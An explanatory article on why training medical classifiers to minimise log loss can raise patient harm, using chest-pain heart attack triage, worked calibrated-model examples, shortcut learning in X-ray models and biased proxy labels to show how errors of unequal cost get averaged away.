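# Loss functions, patient harm and the costs of error in medical AI

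## How a medical classifier is trained and what its errors mean for a patient with chest pain

A medical classifier is a computer model that uses data about a patient, such as symptoms, blood tests or a tracing of the heart, to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain condition. Developers train it on past cases, adjusting it to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The usual loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the recorded diagnoses. It does not measure the harm that wrong answers cause patients, which is far greater for some errors than for others. A model can therefore have a lower loss than before and still harm more people once doctors act on its results.

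Chest pain in the emergency department is a useful example because missed diagnoses and false alarms are both common there, and both do harm. Take a woman of 55 who arrives with mild squeezing in her chest and some nausea. She may have an acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden blockage or near-blockage of blood flow to the heart, which includes heart attack. Or she may have acid reflux or a strained muscle. American emergency departments saw more than 6.5 million visits for chest pain in 2017 (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues, 2021, *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*). Each time, somebody had to decide whether to send the patient home or order a work-up.

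### The work-up and the harm on each side

According to *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), a study of how doctors at one large American hospital test for heart attack, testing usually starts with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a component of heart muscle that leaks into the blood when muscle cells die. Both tests are cheap, but neither is conclusive. Nearly 8% of patients with a heart attack have a normal ECG, according to the clinical review *Identifying Emergency Department Patients With Chest Pain Who Are at Low Risk*, and troponin also rises in heart failure, kidney disease and sepsis.

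If doubt remains, doctors can order a stress test, in which exercise or a drug makes the heart work harder while they check for signs that its blood supply cannot keep up. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes a thin tube into the coronary arteries, injects dye and looks for any blockage on X-ray. The cardiologist can open a blockage during the same procedure with a stent, a small metal tube.

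If the woman has a blockage and goes home, a patch of her heart muscle dies. She may die suddenly of a disturbed heart rhythm or survive with heart failure. Prompt treatment would have improved her chances a good deal. It is hard to measure directly how much worse missed patients do. Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues (2000) found in *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* that heart attack patients who were not hospitalised died at 1.9 times the rate of those who were, after adjustment for risk, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 5.2. The harm also varies between missed patients. Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* that, among Swedish emergency patients with chest pain, 6.6% of those with a fully blocked artery died within 30 days,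 compared with 3.3% of those with other heart attacks.

Now suppose she has reflux and gets the full work-up. Catheterisation exposes her to a large dose of radiation and to dye that can injure the kidneys, and it carries a small risk of stroke. Tavakol, Ashraf and Brener (2012), in *Risks and Complications of Coronary Angiography*, put major complications below 2% and deaths below 0.08%. Reported rates of kidney injury from the dye range from 3.3% to 16.5%, depending on the definition and on how ill the patients were, though most cases are mild and pass within a week. Injuries to the artery where the instrument goes in have become rarer: for diagnostic procedures they fell from 1.7% in 1998 to 0.2% in 2007. A more recent figure comes from the DISCHARGE Trial Group (2022), in *CT or Invasive Coronary Angiography in Stable Chest Pain*, where 1.9% of patients sent for catheterisation had a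 major complication, against 0.5% of those who had a CT scan first. (Those patients had stable chest pain and were not emergencies.)

A hospital stay adds risks such as blood clots, pneumonia, falls and delirium, and takes up a monitored bed that another patient may need. Most patients who have the later tests get no treatment as a result. In the hospital Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, 14.6% of those who had a stress test or catheterisation went on to a stent or bypass surgery. Roughly six in seven therefore took on the risks and costs without either treatment, though a negative result can still be useful.

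### How training works

Gustafsson, Gedon and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of deep learning ECG-based prediction of myocardial infarction*, trained a fairly typical heart attack classifier on emergency patients in the Stockholm region. They had 492,226 ECGs from 214,250 patients. Each case paired an input (a ten-second ECG plus the patient's age and sex) with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. The labels came mainly from a Swedish heart registry, where the discharging physician, who had access to blood tests and sometimes images of the arteries, had recorded the type of heart attack. The researchers used data from 70% of the patients to develop the model and 30% to test it. They kept all of a patient's records in the same group, so the test measured performance on people new to the model.

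For each ECG the model returned probabilities for two types of heart attack and for no heart attack. The training procedure made the cross-entropy, or log loss, small. With only two possible answers, heart attack or none, the formula is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a heart attack in patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had one and 0 if not. One of the two terms in the bracket is always zero, so each patient contributes minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a patient had a heart attack and the model predicted a probability of 5%, the contribution is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. If the model had predicted 95%, the contribution would be about 0.05.

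Training uses gradient descent. For each batch of cases, the computer calculates how a small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers would affect the loss, then moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole training set many times (100 in the Stockholm study).

In the opposite mistake, a patient has reflux and the model gives a heart attack a probability of 95%. This case contributes $-\ln(1-0.95)$ to the loss, which is again 3.0. The formula contains only the label and the predicted probability, so it doesn't account for death, kidney injury or a night in hospital. The two mistakes also produce corrections of equal size in opposite directions, because the slope of one case's loss with respect to the model's raw score (the log-odds, before conversion to a probability) is $p_i - y_i$, which is −0.95 for the missed heart attack and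 +0.95 for the false alarm.

Cross-entropy can still be a suitable loss for medicine because it is a strictly proper measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that only the correct probabilities give such a measure's best expected score. A doctor needs correct probabilities to weigh the harms afterwards. But real models fall short of them, and the formula does not steer the remaining errors away from the patients they would hurt most.

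### From a probability to a decision

The classifier outputs a probability, so someone has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a patient gets the work-up instead of being sent home. Ideally, they choose it by comparing the harm of sending home a patient who has the condition with the harm of working up one who doesn't. Patients above the threshold are true positives if they have the condition and false positives if they don't. Patients below it are false negatives if they have the condition and true negatives if they don't.

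The same arithmetic applies to decisions made without any AI. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, followed 64,404 adults with chest pain in Western Australia through linked records. Within 30 days, 4,429 of them had a diagnosis of ACS or had died of any cause. The departments sent 28,087 patients home, 117 of whom were among those 4,429. Count everyone else as flagged (the hospitals admitted 92% of them), and the usual measures follow:

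- Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition who are flagged, is 4,312 of 4,429, or 97.4%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without the condition who are not flagged, is 27,970 of 59,975, or 46.6%.
- The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 4,312 of 36,317, or 11.9%.
- The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, is 27,970 of 28,087, or 99.6%.

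The low specificity overstates the doctors' errors, since some people with chest pain need a hospital bed for other conditions, such as pneumonia or a clot in the lung. Still, the figures roughly show how many patients a health system keeps in hospital in order to miss very few cases.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a model is right among patients with and without a condition, but nobody knows which group a patient belongs to while they are in the department. Predictive values give the probability that the model's decision about a patient is correct, and they depend heavily on how common the condition is. In *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, the Stockholm researchers Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of 87% for fully blocked arteries at a false positive rate of 5%. Only 0.3% of their ECGs came from patients with such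 a blockage. In 100,000 ECGs with that mix, the model would find about 255 blockages, miss about 38 and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms, some of them in patients with lesser heart attacks.

Two further measures apply to the predicted probabilities, before anyone picks a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible threshold, so the AUC summarizes all thresholds, including those no hospital would use. The Swedish model that Nyström and colleagues built to detect full blockages reached an AUC of 0.95. At the threshold they chose, its specificity was 97.4% and its sensitivity was 62%, compared with a sensitivity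 of 27% for the standard ECG criteria. The model still missed more than a third of the blockages.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 5% of the patients given a 5% risk have the condition. A high AUC does not guarantee calibration, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged. For the woman with chest pain, a risk of 40% would become 0.4%, and she would be sent home under any sensible threshold. They also describe a model for ovarian cancer with an AUC of 0.91, where 23% more women had cancer than the model had predicted.

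### Two meanings of "miss rate"

Doctors and researchers use "miss rate" for two different fractions. The numerator of both is the number of patients wrongly sent home. Dividing it by the number of patients with the condition gives the share of heart attacks missed (one minus sensitivity). Dividing it by the number of patients sent home gives the share of discharged patients who were having a heart attack (one minus the negative predictive value).

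The often-quoted American figure of 2% is of the first kind. Pope and colleagues found that emergency departments had mistakenly discharged 19 of 889 patients with a heart attack. Weinstock and colleagues argue that the right figure is 0.17%, but they treat all 10,689 patients in the study as discharged. Some of those patients were admitted, so 0.17% fits neither definition, and the true rate among discharged patients must have been higher.

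The table sets the two fractions side by side. For the Swedish model it assumes that every patient below the threshold goes home.

| Who or what decides | Condition | Share of cases missed | Miss rate among the discharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Western Australia (Stewart and colleagues) | ACS or death within 30 days | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Model using medical history only (Nyström and colleagues) | Fully blocked artery | 89.7% | 1.8% |
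| Model using history, ECG and troponin (Nyström and colleagues) | Fully blocked artery | 35.9% | 0.7% |

The model in the middle row, which uses only age, sex and medical history, misses nine in ten blockages. Yet fewer than 2% of the patients it would send home have one, because only 1.9% of all the patients had a blockage. Sending everybody home would have done almost as well. A hospital that capped the miss rate among discharged patients at 2%, the upper end of the range considered acceptable in American emergency physicians' guidance, would have accepted this model.

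The rate among discharged patients is still the number that matters to the woman being told she can leave, because it is her risk. It also depends on which patients were eligible for discharge. *Clinical Outcomes, Healthcare Utilization, and Cost* examined a newer, more sensitive troponin test and found that only 5 of 8,045 discharged patients (0.06%) had a heart attack within 30 days. That count included only people whose first visit had shown neither a heart attack nor a raised troponin.

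### Where costs can enter

Developers and hospitals can account for the harm of errors in such a system at four points. They can change the label, for instance by training the model to predict death or lasting heart damage instead of a recorded diagnosis. They can change the training loss so that a missed heart attack counts as much as, say, twenty false alarms. They can leave training alone and change the decision rule, sending patients to the work-up at a predicted risk of 5% instead of the 50% a naive rule would use. Or they can change the evaluation and choose between finished models mainly by the harm their decisions would do, and only secondarily by AUC.

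Giving missed heart attacks extra weight during training raises the predicted risks, so a patient with a true risk of 5% may get a prediction of 50%. Lowering the decision threshold leaves the predictions unchanged. A team that does both without correcting for the raised predictions counts the harm of a missed heart attack twice.

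## How a model can have a lower loss and cause more harm

A model with a lower loss can cause more harm than another model even if every recorded diagnosis is correct and hospitals act on the models' probabilities exactly as they should. This can happen even when both models are perfectly calibrated.

### Two calibrated models

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Two models each sort the patients into a lower-risk and a higher-risk group and predict the same risk for everyone within a group.

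| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 patients at 2.5% (20 attacks) | 200 patients at 40% (80 attacks) | 0.228 | 0.83 |
| Model B | 500 patients at 0.2% (1 attack) | 500 patients at 19.8% (99 attacks) | 0.256 | 0.77 |

The log loss follows from the formula given earlier. In Model A's higher-risk group, the 80 patients with an attack contribute −ln 0.40, or 0.916, each, and the 120 without one contribute −ln 0.60, or 0.511. Doing the same for every group gives

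$$L_A = \frac{80(0.916)+120(0.511)+20(3.689)+780(0.025)}{1000} = 0.228$$

$$L_B = \frac{99(1.619)+401(0.221)+1(6.215)+499(0.002)}{1000} = 0.256$$

To calculate the AUC, we pair each patient who has an attack with each patient who doesn't. Model A gives the patient who has the attack a higher risk in 69% of pairs and the same risk in 28%. Ties count half, so its AUC is 0.83. Model B gives that patient a higher risk in 55% of pairs and the same risk in 45%, so its AUC is 0.77. A developer who went by either measure would choose Model A.

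Suppose one missed heart attack is as harmful as 49 unneeded work-ups. Patients with a risk below 2% should then go home, because of 50 patients at exactly 2%, one has an attack and 49 don't, so the harms balance. Both of Model A's groups are above 2%, so everyone gets the work-up, as they would with no model. Of these patients, 900 don't need it, so the harm is 900 units. With Model B, the hospital sends 500 patients home, one of whom is having a heart attack. The harm is 49 units for the missed attack and 401 for the unneeded work-ups, or 450 in total.

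Raising Model A's threshold to send its 800 lower-risk patients home would miss 20 attacks and increase the harm to 20 × 49 + 120 = 1,100 units.

These numbers are invented to make the reversal easy to see, but it doesn't depend on a cost ratio of exactly 49:

| Cost ratio | Decision threshold | Harm with Model A | Harm with Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 180 | 300 |
| 9 | 10% | 300 | 410 |
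| 19 | 5% | 500 | 420 |
| 49 | 2% | 900 | 450 |
| 99 | 1% | 900 | 500 |

Model B does less harm at thresholds between 0.2% and 6.3%, and Model A does less harm between 6.3% and 40%. Outside those ranges they do equal harm, because both lead to the same decision for everybody.

### What the loss averages

The two models are accurate for different patients. Raising the predicted risk from 19.8% to 40% for a patient who is having a heart attack cuts that patient's contribution to the loss by 0.70. Lowering the predicted risk from 2.5% to 0.2% for a patient who is not having one cuts the contribution by 0.023, about a thirtieth as much. At a threshold of 2%, the patient with the heart attack gets the work-up under either prediction, so only the smaller improvement changes anyone's care, by sparing the other patient a needless work-up.

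There is an exact version of this point. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, set out a result from the 1960s that log loss is a weighted sum of the costs of decisions at every possible threshold. Let $c$ be the threshold, and scale the costs so that a false positive costs $c$ and a false negative $1-c$. If $R(c)$ is the average cost per patient when doctors use that threshold, then

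$$L = \int_0^1 \frac{R(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc$$

The weight $1/(c(1-c))$ is uniform over the log-odds of the threshold $c$. Thresholds between 50% and 67% therefore count about as much as those between 1% and 2%, although no doctor would send home a patient with a 50% chance of a heart attack.

By the formula, Model B's better decisions at thresholds between 0.2% and 6.3% in the example reduce its log loss by 0.015 relative to Model A's. Model A's better decisions between 6.3% and 40% reduce its own by 0.043 relative to Model B's. Model A's total log loss is therefore 0.028 lower, but this advantage comes entirely from thresholds too high for deciding who can safely go home.

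Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data on breast cancer. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a certain cancer risk, but their thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Of four models, the one with the worst log loss (0.193, against about 0.156 for the others) had the lowest average cost of errors over that range, by about a fifth. The researchers had built it around a threshold of 2%, and it did badly at much higher thresholds. The reversal is more interesting than the size of the gain, because none of the four models separated patients well (their AUCs ran from 0.57 to 0.61).

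Other general measures have the same weakness. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) imagined a condition that one patient in five has, fatal if missed and easy to cure if found. One test for it has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 50%, and another has a specificity of 50% and a sensitivity of 95%. The specific test has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, and log loss ranks the tests in the same order. But in 1,000 patients the specific test misses 100 cases, and the sensitive test misses 10. At a cost ratio of 19, acting on the specific test does 1,940 units of harm, and acting on the sensitive test does 590. A doctor using the specific test would be in the same position as the hospital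 with Model A. If the doctor realised that a negative result still leaves a 12% risk, they would ignore the test and treat everyone, which does 800 units of harm.

Assel and colleagues also compared two miscalibrated versions of one model, one that overestimated risk and one that underestimated it. The version that underestimated risk had the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171). At a threshold of 5%, however, the version that overestimated risk did better, by the equivalent of finding ten more cases per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms.

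Choosing by AUC instead doesn't solve the problem. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, ranked forty diabetes models by the range of conditions under which using the model was better than treating everybody or nobody. The top model ranked 23rd by AUC. Its score treated missed cases and false alarms as equally bad, so the two rankings can differ even without giving missed cases more weight.

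### Models too simple to fit every region

Models A and B were calibrated, but a model that is too simple for the data will be wrong somewhere, and training with log loss determines where. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with logistic regression, a standard statistical model in which the log-odds of the outcome follow a straight line as a measurement rises.

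In the example, the measurement is spread evenly from −2 to 2. The true log-odds follow two straight lines that meet in the middle, rising from −1.67 to −1 over the first half and from −1 to 3 over the second. This means the risk rises from 16% at the left end to 27% in the middle and 95% at the right end. A single straight line can't match both halves, and the one with the lowest log loss gives risks of about 7%, 43% and 88% at those three points.

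The researchers measured the damage by net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by the odds of the decision threshold, all divided by the number of patients. At the threshold they chose, the fitted line had a net benefit of 0.036, compared with 0.063 for the best possible decisions.

The same line would be dangerous at a low threshold. Suppose the curve describes chest pain patients and the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 10%. Nobody should be sent home, because every patient's true risk is at least 16%. But the line predicts a risk below 10% for about 9% of patients, so the hospital discharges them at a true risk of 16% to 18%. The line is too low on the left because it was also fitted to the steep right half of the curve. If the hospital used a line fitted to the left half alone, it would send none of these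 patients home, even though that line would have a worse loss overall.

More flexible models can fit both halves, and Gorgels and colleagues found that training such models directly for the threshold improved them little.

### Small groups inside a large average

A flexible model can still fail in a small group of patients without raising the loss much, because the loss is an average over all cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls the underlying problem hidden stratification, meaning that one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has recorded separately.

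The most worrying example in "Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" is a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. When a radiologist reviewed its mistakes, many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then marked whether each test case had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

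About 80% of the test-set X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain. A drain is easy to spot, so a model can lower its loss on most of the positive cases by using the drain as a sign of collapsed lung. But patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually no longer in danger from the collapsed lung, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The overall performance figure mostly reflected how well the model did on patients who had already been diagnosed.

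Newer models have the same problem. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight image models pretrained on large collections of pictures and found that they too used chest tubes as a shortcut. The training data makes this shortcut useful because 74% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a tube, compared with 11% of the others.

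A model can also do badly for a group at a shared cutoff even when it ranks the group's members well. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) sorted patients by how probable a collapsed lung was before the X-ray. With a single cutoff, the model caught 60% of the collapsed lungs in the most probable quarter of patients and 27% in the least probable quarter (with a wide confidence interval, 12% to 43%). The AUCs in the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.86. Some of this gap in detection is reasonable, since an improbable diagnosis needs stronger evidence. But doctors are presumably least likely to look for a condition they don't expect, so warnings would be most useful in the group where the model gives the fewest.

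In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for patient groups that nobody had thought to label. They trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on X-rays, then used a clustering algorithm to sort 22,281 test images into 15 groups by similarity. In one group, marked by high body weight and male sex, the model's accuracy was 89%, slightly above its overall 87%, but its sensitivity was 10% (±10 points), compared with 47% overall. Normal hearts were so common in this group that missing nine in ten enlarged ones hardly affected accuracy.

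### Errors of unequal severity

The untreated collapsed lungs were rarer and more dangerous than the treated ones. The difference in danger would matter even if the two kinds were equally common, because the loss counts each case once, however ill the patient is. The same problem arises with heart attacks. In the Swedish study described earlier, patients with a fully blocked artery died at twice the rate of patients with other heart attacks. If the label is just "heart attack", missing either kind adds the same amount to the loss.

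When a model chooses between more than two diagnoses, the severity of an error also depends on which wrong diagnosis it favors. Cross-entropy ignores this because it uses only the probability given to the correct diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a melanoma, the skin cancer with the highest mortality, and the model gives melanoma 20%. This case adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss, however the model distributes the other 80%. If the model gives that 80% to basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, a surgeon would probably remove the lesion anyway, whereas if it gives the 80% to a harmless mole, the patient is sent home with the melanoma untreated.

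Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, measured the effect of training a model with errors scored by their harm. They first trained a model on seven diagnoses with a cross-entropy that gave rare diagnoses more weight. On the test images, its average accuracy was 77.8% and it recognised 61.4% of the 171 melanomas. They then trained a second model using a table in which dermatologists had scored each possible confusion by its harm. Average accuracy rose only slightly, to 79.2%, but the share of melanomas recognised rose to 79.5%, or about 31 more melanomas. Most of the gain came from melanomas that the first model had classified as moles.

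In another comparison, the less accurate model was safer. In *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained one skin lesion model with a common variant of cross-entropy that concentrates on hard cases, and another with heavier penalties for calling a malignant lesion benign. The first was right 80.9% of the time and missed 39% of the malignant lesions. The second was right 76.1% of the time and missed 18%. The second model missed 65 fewer malignant lesions (56 rather than 121) but raised 76 more false alarms (252 rather than 176), so it does less harm if a missed malignancy is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would put the ratio lower, although the "malignant" group included some precancerous lesions, for which a miss is less serious.

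### What a perfect model would change

Much of this problem would disappear if a model gave every patient the correct probability. The same predictions would then work for every cost ratio, and each hospital would only need to choose its own threshold. That model would also have the lowest expected log loss, because log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule.

The reply is correct, so the gap between loss and harm comes from the imperfections of actual models. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) states that in the long run the true model beats all others under every proper score, but that different proper scores rank imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data.

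A calibrated model can still be imperfect in this sense. Models A and B are both calibrated, yet each gives the same prediction to patients whose risks differ. Suppose Model A's 200 high-risk patients all belong to Model B's higher-risk group. A hospital with both models could then form three groups: 200 patients at 40%, 300 at 6.3% (19 attacks) and 500 at 0.2%. The combined model has a log loss of 0.213 and an AUC of 0.88, both better than either model alone. At every cost ratio, it causes the same harm as the better of the two models, for instance 300 units at a ratio of 9 and 450 at 49.

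The conflict goes away because the combined model uses all the information in both. The ranking of two models can depend on the choice of score when each uses information the other lacks, which according to *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) is common in practice. Model A might use an ECG that picks out the obvious heart attacks, and Model B a blood test that is good at ruling them out. Each could be the best possible model for its own inputs. Training them longer or on more data would then not settle which one a hospital should buy, so the hospital would have to compare them at its own cost ratio.

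Even perfect probabilities are not enough if one label covers outcomes that differ in harm. A model can correctly predict a 5% risk of "heart attack" without predicting how much of that risk comes from full blockages. If each kind of heart attack had its own label and its own harm estimate, correct probabilities would be enough to choose the action with the lowest expected harm.

A model trained in the ordinary way sometimes does about as well as one trained on harm, if experts set the thresholds for acting on its probabilities. Barata and colleagues also tried a simpler task in which the only options were to dismiss a lesion or cut it out. Cutting out lesions when the first model's probability of malignancy was above 50% caught 68.4% of melanomas. Applying thresholds set by experts to the same model's probabilities caught 85.4%, close to the 82.5% caught by a model trained on the experts'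 scores for harm.

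## When the recorded label does not measure harm

A model can predict its label almost perfectly and still do harm, because the label is only what the hospital recorded. It may measure the wrong thing, or exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Even a correct label shows only what happened to the patient, but whether a decision helped or harmed them also depends on what would have happened under a different decision.

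### Labels that stand for something else

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one. Its label was health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers had a large health system's records, covering more than 100,000 patient-years, and the algorithm's inputs and scores. The inputs included diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

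The algorithm's developers designed it to predict costs, and according to slides on the study from SCAN Health Plan, it did so accurately for both Black and white patients. But among patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. They had worse access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and an accurate prediction of their costs underestimated their needs.

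To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

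More training on the same label would have improved the algorithm's cost predictions without helping it find sick people, so it needed a different label. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which removed more than 80% of the bias on one measure.

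Developers of heart attack models also have to choose a label, and Obermeyer asks in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* which recorded variable it should be. Troponin also rises in other illnesses, and billing codes are unreliable because hospitals can earn more by recording serious diagnoses. Developers often use doctors' judgement instead, but a model trained on it also learns the doctors' mistakes. If doctors tend to misdiagnose a certain kind of heart attack as reflux, a model that does the same gets a lower loss than one that finds the heart attack.

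### Labels that exist only for tested patients

Mullainathan and Obermeyer wanted a label that came from looking at the arteries. They trained a model to predict the yield of testing, meaning whether a stress test or catheterisation would lead to a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Their data covered 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients at one large hospital, after excluding people who were 80 or older or too ill to gain much from treatment. The model used 16,405 facts available on arrival, such as the main symptom, past diagnoses and old laboratory results. They trained it on 75% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

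Only 2.9% of the visits led to a test, so the other 97.1% had no label. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

To judge the doctors' decisions, the researchers first worked out when a test is worth doing. A doctor should test a patient if

$$b > \frac{c_T + p\,c_S}{q\,\tau - c_S\,(q-p)}$$

Here $b$ is the probability of a blockage given everything the doctor can find out, including things that are never recorded. The test costs $c_T$ and a stent costs $c_S$. The test detects a share $q$ of blockages and gives a false alarm in a share $p$ of patients without one. The health gained by putting a stent into a blocked artery is $\tau$, in the same units as the costs.

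The rule is to test when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Every test costs $c_T$. The result is positive with probability $p + b(q-p)$, and the patient then gets a stent, which costs $c_S$. Only patients with a detected blockage benefit, so the expected benefit is $bq\tau$. Solving for $b$ gives the formula. In an invented example, a test and a stent each cost 1 unit, and a stent gives a patient with a blockage a benefit of 20 units. If the test detects 90% of blockages and gives false alarms in 5% of patients without one, doctors should test anyone whose risk is above 6.1%.

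Doctors can depart from this rule in two ways. If they earn money from each test, the test costs them less than $c_T$, so they use a lower threshold and test too many people. If they misjudge $b$, they can test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones at the same time. Payment for tests cannot explain why patients who clearly needed a test went untested, so finding such patients would point to errors of judgement.

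Over-testing was the easier half to check, since everyone involved had a test result. The yield ran from 1% in the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost $89,714 per life-year gained on average, which looks reasonable by American standards. But 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year, a common upper limit. In the lowest-risk fifth the figure was $1.35 million, and in the highest-risk fifth it was $46,017. (These figures assume, on the basis of trials, that prompt treatment averts a quarter of the life-years a blockage would cost.)

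Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients whose predicted risk was as high as that top fifth's. In the data kept for evaluation, doctors had found 266 blockages, and the model's predictions implied another 2,738 among untested high-risk patients. If those predictions were right, doctors would have had to miss about nine in ten blockages, which is a reason to doubt that they had simply overlooked the untested patients.

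The predictions were too high because doctors had information that the model lacked. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021) looks at visits with an ECG, some of which showed ST elevation, a raised segment of the tracing that often means a blocked artery. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with ST elevation were 7 percentage points more likely to be tested, and the yield of their tests was 25 points higher. So the doctors were using the ECG well. When the researchers added the full tracing to the model, predicted risk fell for about 97.5% of patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

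Giving a model the information doctors used to choose whom to test can lower its risk estimates for almost everyone. Suppose 200 patients have identical records apart from their ECGs. Forty have a worrying ECG and a 40% risk of a blockage, and 160 have a normal ECG and a 5% risk. Doctors test all of the first 40 and 20 of the others, and find 17 blockages in 60 tests, a yield of 28%. A model trained on those 60 patients without their ECGs predicts a 28% risk for all 200. The 140 untested patients all have normal ECGs, so their real risk is 5%, which a model with the ECG would predict.

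Doctors also have information besides the ECG that the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks and how they describe the pain. Adding one missing input doesn't solve the problem, and neither does a lower loss on the tested patients.

Developers need to find out what happened to the patients nobody tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted deaths, cardiac arrests and later heart attack diagnoses within 30 days, accepting a diagnosis only if a troponin test supported it. Clinical decision rules treat a rate above 2% as a reason to test. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone, but it was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group.

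The 15.6% is a rough figure because the top group is small, at 0.15% of untested patients, or fewer than 100 visits in the evaluation data. The figure also includes deaths from any cause. But the researchers probably missed some heart attacks, because they could see later diagnoses only if patients returned to the same health system, and an unaffiliated hospital was two blocks away.

The study also gives a reason not to train a model on the doctors' testing decisions. At the same predicted risk, patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients. A model that imitated the doctors would also give chest pain too much weight and tend to overlook heart attacks that start with nausea or weakness.

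### High risk and benefit from treatment

The follow-up shows that some untested patients were in danger, but a test helps only if it leads to a treatment that works. The rule above accounts for this with $\tau$, the gain from treatment. If a frail patient would gain 5 units from a stent instead of 20, the threshold in the invented example rises from 6.1% to 29%. If the patient would gain nothing, no risk is high enough to justify the test.

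Suppose a man of 79 has a 20% chance of dying within a month, whatever doctors do, and a woman of 55 has a 6% chance that prompt treatment would cut to 3%. A model trained to predict death should rank him far above her. If the hospital uses the ranking to decide who gets catheterisation, he faces the risks of the procedure without benefiting from it, and she may wait too long.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer doubt that the doctors in the study recognised the danger and decided against testing because the patients were too frail. The untested patients they would have tested were 58.5 years old on average, close to the tested patients (57.8) and ten years younger than those with a recorded reason to avoid invasive treatment. Doctors also order an ECG for almost anyone they suspect of a heart problem, however frail, because it guides drugs and monitoring. Yet among the highest-risk untested patients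 without an ECG, 4.3% died or had a cardiac event within 30 days. That is lower than the 7.5% for all untested patients at that level of risk, which suggests the doctors recognised some of the danger, but it is still twice the clinical threshold.

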